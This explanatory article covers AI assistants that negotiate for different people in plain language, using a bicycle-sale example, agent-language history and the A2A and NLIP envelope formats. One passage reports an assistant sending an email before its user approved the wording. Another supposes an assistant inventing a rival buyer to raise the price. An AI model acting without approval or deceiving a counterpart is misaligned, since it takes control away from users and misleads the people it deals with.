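# AI personal assistants that talk to each other in ordinary language on behalf of different people

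## What happens when two people's assistants deal with each other

An AI personal assistant is a program that runs errands for one person, its user, with access to some of that person's data and accounts. It can answer an email, book a flight or look for a second-hand bicycle. Most errands involve someone else, and now that millions of people have set up assistants, that person may have one too. The other person's assistant is called the counterpart. The two assistants have to agree on whatever their users want settled, such as the time of a meeting or the price of the bicycle.

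Programs can communicate in formats that engineers fixed beforehand, field by field, as banks' computers do when they exchange payments. AI assistants can also write to each other as human secretaries do, because the technology inside them reads and writes ordinary language. One proposal is that they need nothing else, and that English, Arabic or Chinese would serve as the common interface between any two assistants. Whether that is enough depends on what kind of program an assistant is and what the two have to get done.

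### From language model to assistant

Every such assistant relies on a large language model, a program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing by having it predict which word or piece of a word comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To write a reply, the model predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A plain chatbot does little more than this, so the person using it has to carry out any actions beyond the conversation.

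A model cannot run an errand on its own. It does not even remember the user between conversations, because anything it needs to take into account must be in the text it receives. Developers therefore build software around it. One part of this software gives the assistant a memory by keeping notes about the user (prefers an aisle seat, is away on Thursdays) and adding the relevant ones to the model's text when a task comes up. Another part provides tools, which are operations such as searching the web or sending an email. When the model writes a request for a tool in a set format, the software carries out the operation and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, perhaps by requesting another tool.

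Tools can do much more once the user connects accounts, because searching Ana's inbox or paying with Ana's card requires her login. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot can help word an email, while an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to reply, and send the reply. "Agent" is the industry's word for a model that acts through tools.

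That last act needs permission, and users and developers are still working out how to handle it. Some users want to approve every email before it is sent, while others only want to hear that the job is done. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes drafting a reply to a company's press representative through an assistant called Instinct, which sent the email before Bhatia had approved the final wording. No harm resulted, and Bhatia has since told the assistant to ask first. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta uses a separate agent, Sentinel, to check that its assistant, Muse, does nothing online that the user has not approved. Instinct's terms of service even authorize it to enter binding agreements on the user's behalf, according to *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (ClawBeat,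 2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

### Two users and no common boss

Groups of AI agents already exchange messages. A programmer may have several working on the same piece of software, with one writing code while another tests it. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, looks instead at separate products that talk to each other, so that one person's agent deals with the agent of a boss or a wife. The messages may look much the same in both cases, but the situation is quite different when the agents act for different people.

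Two people's assistants have separate goals, unlike a team of agents whose owner means them to share one. Ana and Ben may both want the sale of the bicycle to go through, but every dollar off the price saves her a dollar and loses him one. Ben's assistant is therefore negotiating as well as informing when it describes the bicycle, and Ana's assistant has to read the description with that in mind.

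A team of assistants can pool all its data because it belongs to one owner. Ana's assistant may hold her budget, her calendar and an email telling a friend how badly she wants this bicycle. Ben's assistant has no claim to any of that, but Ana's has to share some of it, such as her free hours on Saturday, for the two to arrange anything.

If two agents on a team disagree, their owner can decide. When the assistants belong to different users, such as Ana and Ben, nobody has that authority over both. Neither assistant can give the other orders or inspect its records, and anything that binds both users needs the consent of both. The assistants may also come from different companies and run on different models.

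### Ana, Ben and a bicycle

Ben has advertised a used bicycle for $140 but would accept as little as $100. Ana would pay up to $150. Economists call these limits reservation prices, meaning the worst price at which each party would still make the deal. Each side normally keeps its own private.

Any price between $100 and $150 leaves both of them better off than no sale. If the price is *p* dollars, Ana gains 150 − *p* and Ben gains *p* − 100, so their gains always add up to $50. At the asking price of $140, Ben gains $40 and Ana gains $10; at $125, each gains $25. Ana's assistant could close the deal at once by accepting $140. Haggling could save her at most another $40, and the assistant has to find out how much of that it can get without seeing Ben's limit. The two assistants must also settle what comes with the bicycle (Ben has a lock and a set of lights) and when Ana will collect it.

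From start to finish the exchange has six steps.

1. Find the counterpart. Ana's assistant has come across the advertisement. It now needs an address at which Ben's assistant takes messages: a phone number, an email address, an account on some network that both of them use. Failing that, it has to write to Ben himself.

2. Establish whom the counterpart speaks for. The program that replies might be Ben's, or it might be a swindler's. Ana's assistant needs some ground for believing that it acts for the person who owns the bicycle and that he has allowed it to sell. Ben's assistant needs similar assurance that there is a real buyer who can pay.

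3. State the request. Ana's assistant writes that its user would like to buy the bicycle in the advertisement and asks whether it is still for sale. In ordinary language this takes a sentence.

4. Exchange facts and offers. The frame size, the state of the brakes and the days on which each user is free all come up here, and so do prices. Suppose Ana's assistant opens at $105 and Ben's comes down to $130, but without the lights. At every message each assistant draws on private data and selects what to pass on.

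5. Agree. Say they arrive at $120 with the lock, without the lights, for collection on Saturday at ten. Both assistants must now hold the same terms. If Ana's has recorded that the lights are included, the quarrel will take place on Ben's doorstep.

6. Act. Ana's assistant pays, Ben's takes the advertisement down, both enter the appointment in their users' calendars, and on Saturday Ana goes to fetch the bicycle. Up to this point the two programs have only exchanged text. Now money moves, and getting it back may be a good deal harder than sending a correction.

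The middle steps often repeat. If Ben's assistant mentions a rusty chain after the two have agreed on a price, Ana's assistant may well reopen the price negotiation, which takes them back to the fourth step.

People find the other party and learn who it is almost without noticing, by ringing the number in an advertisement and listening to who picks up. Both steps are obstacles for software. *Situation Room Update*, from the newsletter Trusted Agents, looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that how one agent finds the right other one matters more than what the agents posted there. An agent that acts for a customer needs a destination, a way to tell whom it is dealing with, and a clear account of what it may do on arrival.

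### The assistants people use in 2026

Assistants belonging to different people already deal with each other, in simpler cases than Ana's. The clearest example is Instinct, made by a 14-employee company that Noah Shinn, now 23, founded about a year ago. Instinct has a phone number, an email address and a computer in the cloud, but no app. Users text it, call it or forward it their mail. *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells the story that made Instinct famous. A couple who had been shown on the stadium's big screen at the US Open wanted the clip, so they sent Instinct their seat numbers. It spent 18 hours emailing the tournament, looking for recordings and asking customer service, until it reached the editing staff and got the file.

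Instinct can coordinate plans with the Instinct assistants of friends and coworkers whom the user trusts, and the assistants can send each other PDFs, images and spreadsheets (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*). Shinn described how people use this in an interview with the podcast host Patrick O'Shaughnessy, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026). In an everyday case, a user asks to meet a certain person this week, and the two assistants find a time that suits both calendars and schedule the appointment. In a more elaborate case, the assistants of about six friends jointly plan an outing every weekend, using everyone's free hours, shared interests and even recent Spotify listening to choose a show they might all like. Once, the friends had Instinct order a large Uber, which collected them one after another along a planned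 route, and each got a message a few minutes before it was time to go downstairs.

An assistant's access to another person's data depends on that person's relationship with the assistant's user. In Shinn's account, spouses may open nearly everything to each other's assistants, while a colleague's assistant might see only free hours and emails about a shared project.

A founder who is raising money has a strong incentive to tell such stories, but users have also posted their own. Hylak reproduces two from September 2026. One user told Instinct to contact a boyfriend's Instinct and plan a surprise. Another had Instinct ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code, and that post drew more than a million views.

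These cases are easier than the bicycle sale. One company runs the assistants on both sides, and the users have linked them in advance, so the first two steps are largely complete before the first message. The friends want roughly the same outing, and a meeting at a bad hour can be rescheduled. Ana and Ben, by contrast, have never met, they want different prices, and Ana could lose her money. None of these accounts of Instinct describes a sale like theirs between two users' assistants.

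Nearly all the figures on Instinct's size come from the company or its founder. Huxiu's *又一个00后造富神话* (2026) reports that the invitation-only test began in early 2026 and passed 100,000 users over the summer. On September 28 the company announced that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, four times its valuation a month earlier. In mid-October newcomers still needed an invitation, and someone had paid $300 for one on eBay. Shinn put recent growth at 10 to 11 percent a day. At that rate the number of users doubles every week, which cannot last long, since 100,000 users would become about 30 million in two months. Shinn says the service is held back by limited computing capacity, which takes months to arrive.

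Spending is perhaps a better guide to how much people entrust to Instinct. Shinn reports transactions at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. Users who buy things through Instinct spend over $1,300 a month on average. Those figures imply about 64,000 buyers, which is believable for a service of this size. About 40 percent of users link a card after roughly three weeks. By late November the attention had reached the Gulf, where Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026), whose title means "Instinct: Smart Personal Assistant or Trojan Horse?", introduced the service as a series of chats on WhatsApp or Telegram.

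Muse is far bigger, at least by number of accounts. Meta launched it on September 8, 2026 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and within two weeks it topped the free-app charts in Apple's and Google's stores there. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Meta also says it can fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf", which would cover most of what Ana needs. By October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, though they may not all use it regularly. In November Meta added a voice feature, which Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Meta makes Muse agents speak* as a way for users to talk with their own assistant. It doesn't help assistants talk to each other.

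Dotson counts roughly a dozen prominent products, including the startups Poke, Wajo and Ollie and the agent versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceX's Grok and Apple's Siri. Huxiu adds ByteDance, Tencent and Manus. With so many makers, Ana's and Ben's assistants will often come from different companies, and in that case a network that links one Instinct to another can't connect them.

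## The argument for ordinary language as the common interface

If Ana's assistant and Ben's come from different companies, those companies could build a link between their two products. In 2017, Amazon and Microsoft announced a similar link between their voice assistants, Alexa and Cortana. It let people reach Cortana through Amazon's speakers and Alexa through Windows computers. But Khari Johnson of VentureBeat pointed out in 2018 that it apparently did nothing to help the two assistants deal with each other. He wanted all the makers of assistants to agree on a common framework instead. Engineers had reached the same conclusion long before him, largely by counting the links needed to connect every pair of products separately.

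### Counting the links

An adapter is software that converts one product's messages into another's and back. Linking every pair of *n* products directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 adapters. The dozen or so prominent assistants of 2026 would need about 66, and a hundred products would need 4,950. If each product instead converts to and from one shared interface, a hundred products need a hundred adapters, and adding another product takes one more rather than a hundred more.

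Finin, Labrou and Mayfield (1995), in *KQML as an agent communication language*, made the same calculation for one-way translators. They found that *n* products need *n*(*n* − 1) translators without a common format and 2*n* with one. For a hundred products, that is 9,900 translators compared with 200.

The arithmetic is fine, but it doesn't favour English. A form with twenty boxes would save just as many adapters, provided everybody adopted it. The case for ordinary language needs some further steps:

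1. Custom links multiply too fast, so assistants need a shared interface.
2. The usual kind of shared interface is a structured protocol, which fixes the fields, the allowed values and the order of messages in advance. It works only between makers who agree on what every field means.
3. Makers rarely reach such agreements, and new products and features keep reopening them.
4. Language models can already read and write ordinary language. Makers who let their assistants exchange plain text (a language interface, for short) can therefore skip the agreement.

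Much of the evidence that such agreements are hard to reach comes from the 1990s, when researchers tried to give software agents a common language of their own.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

Around 1990 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Knowledge Sharing Effort. Dozens of researchers from universities and companies looked for ways to let separately built programs exchange knowledge. One result was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which *Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) describes in detail.

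KQML's designers started from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as asking, ordering or promising. Every KQML message therefore opens with a word for the sender's act. "Tell" states a fact, and "ask-one" requests a single answer. The developers' page, *The KQML Language*, also lists "ask-all" for requesting every answer, "subscribe" for requesting running updates, and "advertise" for announcing which requests a program will accept.

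Labrou and colleagues illustrate the format with a question about the price of IBM shares. For Ana and Ben the equivalent would look like this:

```
(ask-one
   :sender      ana-assistant
   :receiver    ben-assistant
   :reply-with  question-1
   :language    LPROLOG
   :ontology    USED-BICYCLES
   :content     (PRICE bicycle-17 ?price))
```

The question mark in the last line marks a blank for Ben's program to fill. "Reply-with" gives a label to quote in the answer, and "language" names the notation used for the content. Ben's program would answer with a "tell" message containing the same label and the content (PRICE bicycle-17 140).

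KQML software handles everything in this message except the content, which it passes on without reading it. KQML therefore specifies that Ana's program is asking a question, but not what PRICE means. PRICE is defined in the ontology, a written vocabulary for one subject that sets out what each term means and how the terms relate. Someone would have to write USED-BICYCLES, deciding whether a price includes accessories and whether frame sizes are in inches or centimetres, and both programs would have to follow it. If it had no term for lights, Ben's program could not offer any. Finin and colleagues thought that people need this kind of shared understanding too. A physicist and a car enthusiast both speak English, but they may not mean the same thing by "velocity".

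A second group, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), wanted an official standard. By January 2000 it had 56 member organisations from 17 countries, with European and Asian technology companies among the most active. Its language, FIPA-ACL, has almost the same syntax as KQML. The message types include "propose", "accept-proposal", "cancel" and "not-understood". FIPA made the full list a standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

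The two languages differ in how they define the acts. Both do it through the beliefs and wishes of the programs involved. In the definition that Labrou and Finin worked out for KQML, a program may "tell" something only if it believes it and knows that the receiver wants to know. Ben's program could not volunteer that the chain is rusty, unless the designers added another message type for unrequested news. FIPA's nearest equivalent, "inform", has three conditions:

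- The sender believes the statement.
- The sender does not believe that the receiver already has any view on whether it is true.
- The sender intends the receiver to come to believe it.

Under these rules, Ben's program may bring up the chain. But once the two programs have settled on $120, neither may use "inform" to repeat the price, because each believes the other knows it. That rules out an ordinary read-back, in which one side restates what was agreed so the other can confirm or correct it. Labrou and colleagues concluded that such differences made an exact translation between the two languages generally impossible.

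### Beliefs that nobody can inspect

Suppose Ben's program informs Ana's that another buyer has offered $135, when no such buyer exists. This breaks FIPA's rules if the program's records showed that the offer was false, but not if they mistakenly listed it as real. Ana's program cannot determine which happened because it cannot inspect Ben's program.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, has pressed this objection since 1998. In his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh 2018), he still called compliance impossible under definitions of this kind. That is a serious fault in a standard for strangers, who most need to establish when someone has broken it. Haggling made the problem worse, because the language assumes that speakers are sincere, yet FIPA itself acknowledged that a party may bid one price while prepared to accept another.

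Other specialists came to agree with Singh. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers who disagreed about much else accepted that FIPA's definitions do not suit open settings, where independent parties meet. They preferred to define each message by the public commitments it creates. For instance, an offer commits the seller to deliver the goods if the buyer pays. Anyone who has the messages and knows what happened afterwards can check whether the seller kept that commitment.

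In his part of that paper, Singh went further, advising his colleagues to stop looking for message types that mean the same everywhere. For example, a price quote is the price of the last sale on a stock exchange, a firm offer in a shop, and the bid to beat in an auction. He wanted each trade or community to maintain its own dialect.

His example suggests an advantage of ordinary language, since people use the word "price" in all of these places and usually know from the setting what it commits them to. Language models have also been trained on text about all of them. Ordinary language solves only part of the problem, though. Ana's assistant can't inspect the inside of Ben's language model any more than it could inspect a KQML program's beliefs, and an assistant can invent a rival buyer as easily in English as in FIPA-ACL. But English, unlike KQML and FIPA-ACL, has centuries of custom about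 what a person who says "I'll take it for $120" has promised.

### Why the languages spread so little

KQML found users beyond the people who made it, but after eight years of work, programs from different groups generally still could not communicate with each other. Labrou and colleagues blamed this mainly on research groups having nothing to gain from connecting their systems to anyone else's. No official body controlled the language, so groups were free to vary it, and each wrote its own software for sending messages. FIPA-ACL had such a body, but as of spring 1998 no one had published a working system described as using it. Neither language had attracted a major internet company.

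The formal definitions were hard to use. Some of the logic behind them had no efficient translation into running code. Labrou and colleagues expected programmers to rely instead on their own idea of what a word such as "tell" means, so in practice the shared meaning came partly from English.

Labrou and colleagues thought the field had spent too much effort on definitions and too little on the dull services every programmer needs, such as a registry of agents, a way to find other agents and a way to confirm who they are. In 1999 nobody could register an agent just by sending a message somewhere. The first two steps of the bicycle sale are finding the counterpart and establishing whom it speaks for, and changing the language agents use doesn't provide a way to do either. If Labrou and colleagues were right about what held KQML back, language models remove the obstacle researchers argued about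 most but not the more practical one, the lack of these services.

### What language models change

They do remove a lot of work, since no one has to write USED-BICYCLES. A model has learned from an enormous amount of text that bicycles have lights, that sellers sometimes throw in a lock, and that "needs a bit of love" means the buyer should expect repairs. Ben's assistant can mention the rusty chain even though no one planned a field for it.

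The same message also works if Ben has no assistant, because he can read it and type an answer himself. He could not realistically do that with a KQML message. Ana can also read the conversation afterwards to see what her assistant said. Finin and colleagues already wanted an agent language that people could read, and English meets that requirement rather better than KQML's parenthesized syntax did.

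Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare older agents with those built on language models and describe natural language as a "universal medium" for coordinating the newer kind. They also note that ordinary language is ambiguous. The formal languages used by older agents existed partly to prevent the misreadings that result.

The most detailed engineering proposal is *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (2026), by Verma, Bertino and colleagues, who work at IBM, eBay, ServiceNow and several universities. They posted it in February as an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF had not endorsed it at the time.

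In this scheme, each side keeps its own internal format, and a language model at each end translates between that format and plain text. For example, an agent might report its network address to a registry. The agent stores a machine name and a port number, while the registry stores web addresses. The agent sends a sentence giving its machine and port, and the registry's model turns the sentence into a web address. If the registry's owners later switch to a format with three separate fields, they only have to change their own translation, whereas under a structured protocol every agent that uses the registry would need an update.

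This is a good answer to the third step of the argument, about agreements that keep reopening. Verma and colleagues also recommend checking the translation with a read-back, in which the registry turns its stored record back into a sentence and the agent compares that sentence with its own record. This should reveal a missing or garbled field.

But they still require agreement on content. They ask the IETF to define what a registration must contain, including the machine name, the port, the organisation that owns the agent and the provider of its security certificate. The sentence can take any form as long as it covers those points. For a bicycle sale, the equivalent would be a checklist of price, accessories, time and place. Assistant makers would still have to agree on the checklist, but that is a smaller job than agreeing on an ontology and a message format, and people in any trade have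 often done it already.

### Three meanings of "universal"

People who call language a universal interface may be making any of three claims. The first is that any two assistants can talk without prior arrangement between their makers. The second is that language can express any matter the users want settled. The third, and strongest, is that two assistants need nothing besides language to complete an errand. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For example, Ben's assistant may understand Ana's and be able to discuss the bicycle's rusty chain, but Ana may still have no proof that Ben owns the bicycle.

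Verma and colleagues argue that ordinary language can serve as a widely shared interface. They extend the idea to images, audio and video, which each side's model would interpret for itself. *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes NLIP, the protocol that the IETF proposal builds on, which is designed to work across many human languages so that users can keep their own. But NLIP sends the text inside a structured wrapper, so its supporters evidently don't think ordinary language is enough by itself. The standards body Ecma International approved NLIP in December 2025, according to ServiceNow's *Ecma TC56 NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol)* (2025).

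The pseudonymous writer Roon (2022) took the slogan in the title of *Text Is the Universal Interface* from Douglas McIlroy, a pioneer of the Unix operating system who advised programmers in the 1970s to write small programs that pass text to one another. Roon saw language models as the next stage. They could play chess because people write chess games down as text, and one helped a robot by judging which of several possible actions made sense, such as finding a sponge before washing the dishes. Roon suggested that with a smart enough model and a good enough prompt, text might handle every business problem.

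That is an ambitious claim about range. It concerns a person or company giving problems to a model, so it offers little support for reach between two strangers' assistants. Even on range, *Text Is the Universal Interface* makes an exception for photos, videos and graphical interfaces, which are not text themselves, though people would control them through text.

Recto (2025), in *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, objects that Roon conflates structured text with ordinary language. The text that Unix programs exchange is a data format that people happen to be able to read. A program that lists files prints their names in a regular way, which lets the next program process them. Free prose lacks this regularity. The KQML message above is also text, but it isn't ordinary language. Half a century of Unix is therefore good evidence for plain, readable formats, but very little evidence for having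 programs converse in ordinary language. Recto also borrows a warning from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about interfaces "too fuzzy to be precise in". Users can state almost any problem to a model, and may take this as a sign that the model can solve it.

A third group of writers starts from economics. Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private bargains if bargaining cost nothing. In reality, they have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result, and these transaction costs often exceed the bargain's value. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects personal agents to cut these costs drastically. An agent could tell millions of other agents that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if the detour took under ten minutes.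 Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly expects agents to represent people faithfully and negotiate for them at low cost.

These hopes concern the range of preferences people can express. Ordinary language can state the ten-minute detour in a few words, while a conventional form has no box for it. Yet Krier wants the resulting preferences to become "explicit, machine-readable prices", with automated escrow to hold payments, reputation systems, and courts for when somebody refuses to pay. Krier also takes up the idea of a "virtual agent economy" from Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in which agents transact at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. That prediction could come true just as well if the agents exchanged only fixed forms.

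Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, come closest to an argument based on language itself. They note that a film service's recommendation software accepts only the kinds of data its makers planned for, whereas an AI agent can in principle take any statement or request as input. They are mainly describing what users tell their own agents. They also expect bargaining to spread because an agent's time costs little. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, and conduct many such negotiations at once.

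Shahidi and colleagues, however, predict more structure in the market around these agents. Websites may offer agents separate interfaces with machine-readable prices and consent signals, alongside systems for proving identity. The researchers also warn that when a tailored job application takes no effort to write, employers receive far too many and learn less from each one. Ben could have the same problem if four hundred assistants sent him persuasive messages about one bicycle.

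None of these proponents argues that ordinary language is enough on its own. Anyone can type "I am Ben's assistant", so the message doesn't prove who sent it. If an assistant asks to transfer $120 between bank accounts, the money doesn't move unless another system acts on the request. The claims worth arguing about are those about reach and range.

### Two models and one list of bullet points

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, objects to connecting one person's agent to another's. He compares it to using ChatGPT to turn bullet points into an email that the recipient then turns back into bullet points with ChatGPT.

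The bicycle sale illustrates his point. Ana's assistant has three facts to send: the price is $105, the lock is included, and the day is Saturday. It writes them into a courteous paragraph, and Ben's assistant extracts the same three facts from it. A short form would have made both steps unnecessary, and either model could have made a mistake.

Converting structured data into a sentence and back is hard to justify if both assistants already use the same fields. But two programs from different makers may not be able to read each other's data. In Verma and colleagues' example, the agent's record and the registry's do not match, and the sentence between them serves as a translation. Ordinary language is most useful at first contact, before the two sides know whether they share a format.

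Some of what Ana needs to know also didn't start out as a bullet point. Suppose Ben's notes say that the back brake squeals in the rain and that his sister, who is about Ana's height, found the saddle a little high. A schema, the machine-checkable description of the fields in a message, would probably have no field for the saddle comment. Ben's assistant could leave the comment out or put it in a field marked "other", which would have to hold ordinary language.

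A language interface also doesn't require the courteous paragraph. "$105 with the lock, Saturday?" is ordinary language, and Ben could answer it himself. Willison's objection is a strong one against padding and against prose between programs that already share a form. The overhead of using ordinary language has to be measured. Verma and colleagues report that NLIP added little or no overhead in their tests and in many cases outperformed registration through a more traditional interface, but they give no figures.

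## The structured envelope around the words

Other protocols also send plain text inside a structured wrapper, as NLIP does. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols that have real users. All the agent-to-agent protocols in the sample can carry structured data as well as free text, and they keep track of which session a message belongs to.

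Engineers call such a wrapper an envelope. It holds what a program needs before it gets to the words, in fields that ordinary software can check without a language model. For Ana's first message to get anywhere, the two sides have to settle six matters:

- **Transport:** how the message travels from one computer to another.
- **Discovery:** where Ben's assistant receives messages, and what it can do.
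- **Identity:** who sent the message, and on whose behalf.
- **Task state:** which errand the message belongs to, and how far that errand has got.
- **Content format:** whether the content is text, a photo or a set of labelled values.
- **Meaning:** what the words or values refer to, and what they commit anyone to.

Protocol designers can fix each of these in advance or let the assistants work it out in conversation. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) fixes much more than NLIP does.

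### Ana's first message in A2A and NLIP

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, two months later. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) gives 1.0.1 as A2A's stable version in November 2026.

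In A2A, the side that wants something done is the client, and the side that does it is the server. Ana's assistant is the client here. Under the rules of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, its first message could look like this:

```
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: ben-assistant.example.com
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer anas-credential

{
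  "message": {
    "messageId": "ana-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "My user would like to buy the bicycle
                in the advertisement. Is it still for sale?"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The first five lines are an ordinary web request. They give the address of Ben's assistant, the version of A2A (the last digit of 1.0.1 doesn't affect compatibility) and a credential, which is a code that Ben's side accepts as proof of who is calling. The message itself is in the curly brackets and needs only an identifier, a role and at least one part. "ROLE_USER" marks a message from the client, which here is Ana's assistant, not Ana.

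Ecma International (2025) published NLIP as five standards and an explanatory report. The core standard is Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025). Under it, Ana's assistant could send this:

```
{
  "Format": "text",
  "Subformat": "English",
  "Content": "My user would like to buy the bicycle
              in the advertisement. Is it still for sale?",
  "Submessages": [
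    {
      "Format": "token",
      "Subformat": "conversation_ana-assistant",
      "Content": "bicycle-errand-1"
    }
  ]
}
```

Only the first three fields are required. The submessage holds a token, a label that Ana's assistant made up for this conversation. Ben's assistant must return the token unchanged with its reply so that Ana's assistant can tell which errand the reply concerns.

(The sentence runs over two lines in both examples only to fit the page.) In both envelopes, only that sentence mentions the bicycle. Asking Ana's question in KQML, by contrast, first required a vocabulary for used bicycles.

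### Finding Ben's assistant

Transport involves no ordinary language. NLIP and A2A can both run over HTTP, the web's protocol, and both have alternatives for other kinds of traffic. NLIP requires encryption in every system beyond a prototype. A2A also has standard error codes. If Ben's assistant supports only an older version of A2A, Ana's assistant gets a fixed error that its software can recognise without a language model.

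For discovery, A2A relies on the Agent Card, a machine-readable description that the server side publishes. A minimal card for Ben's assistant would be:

```
{
  "name": "Ben's assistant",
  "description": "Sells second-hand goods for its user",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://ben-assistant.example.com",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
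  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "sell-bicycle",
    "name": "Bicycle sale",
    "description": "Answers questions and takes offers
                    on one used bicycle",
    "tags": ["bicycle", "second-hand"]
  }]
}
```

The address, the version and the accepted formats have fixed places, so a program can read them directly. The description of each skill is free prose, and A2A has no official list of skills or required term for "sells bicycles", so a client still needs a language model or a person to judge whether this is the right agent. The tags help a little, since a catalogue can use them to filter thousands of cards for "bicycle" without running a model.

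NLIP's core standard has no such card. Ana's assistant would instead ask in a "control" message, a type the standard reserves for questions about the other side's policies and settings, and the answer would come back in words. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a set of slides from the committee behind the standard, presents this as an advantage because nobody has to configure anything. It suits an assistant whose abilities change from week to week, but it takes an extra message, and a model's time, to get facts that a card would have listed.

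Neither approach solves Ana's original problem, which is getting the address. A2A clients look for the card at a standard location on a website, but Ben probably has no website, and his assistant shares its maker's domain with everyone else's. A2A has a field for a routing label that identifies one agent among many at the same address, but Ana's assistant would still have to learn the domain and the label from somewhere, most likely from the advertisement. Catalogues of cards could help, but Rijo points out that A2A defines no standard way to query one. Labrou and colleagues were already complaining about missing registries in 1999. Sander and colleagues found that decentralized discovery, which needs no central directory, is rare among the protocols they classified.

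Existing cards don't all follow the format. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory on the website APIs.io, listed 421 providers with a card as of September 2026. It listed 258 of them as having the correct structure, while 36 were still at an old web address that a current client won't check. But the directory marks cards down for using the field name "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires and which the Agentic AI Foundation lists among that version's changes. Some of the cards that failed may therefore be correct, which makes the figure of 258 hard to rely on. The confusion over the field name does, however, support the directory's claim that the format is fragmenting.

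### Establishing whom it speaks for

KQML messages had a field for the sender, but neither of Ana's two messages has one, because both protocols use credentials to handle identity outside the sentence.

An Agent Card can list the credentials the server accepts, such as a key issued by its operator or a login through another service. These methods work best between parties with an existing relationship. A company can give its suppliers keys, but Ben's assistant has no prior connection to Ana. It could accept messages from anyone, since the card's security fields are optional, but then its only information about callers would be what they chose to tell it.

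The operator of an agent may sign its card cryptographically, which lets a client check that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. If the key belongs to a well-known assistant company, Ana's assistant has reason to believe it is dealing with that company's software. The signature doesn't show that Ben owns the bicycle or has agreed to sell it.

Businesses have already run into a version of this gap. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents onto A2A. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person who had asked the question, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A. It could add the missing information itself because the agents all worked for one company, but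 Ana and Ben have no shared engineering department to do that.

In NLIP, an assistant can attach an authentication token, another label that the other side must return unchanged. Whoever created the token must be able to match it to real credentials. The core standard also permits exchanges without authentication. A companion standard, Ecma International's *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), adds requirements, and anyone who claims to follow NLIP must meet one of its profiles.

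Under either protocol, a separate system has to provide evidence of what a user has authorised, such as a signed record of an assistant's spending limit.

### Keeping track of the sale

When Ben's assistant receives Ana's question over A2A, it can reply with a single message or open a task, which is a numbered record of an errand. A task is always in one of a few fixed states, which could apply to the bicycle sale as follows.

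| Task state | Possible use in the bicycle sale |
|---|---|
| Submitted | Ben's assistant has accepted Ana's request for processing |
| Working | It is checking with Ben |
| Input required | It has countered at $130 and is waiting for an answer |
| Authentication required | It wants a credential before it goes on |
| Completed | The errand is finished |
| Failed | An error ended the errand |
| Canceled | Ana's assistant withdrew in time |
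| Rejected | Ben's assistant has declined to sell |

If Ben takes two days to reply, Ana's assistant can check the state of the task without a conversation, or ask Ben's side to notify it of any change. Software can also act on the states reliably, for example by reminding Ana whenever a task has waited an hour for her input.

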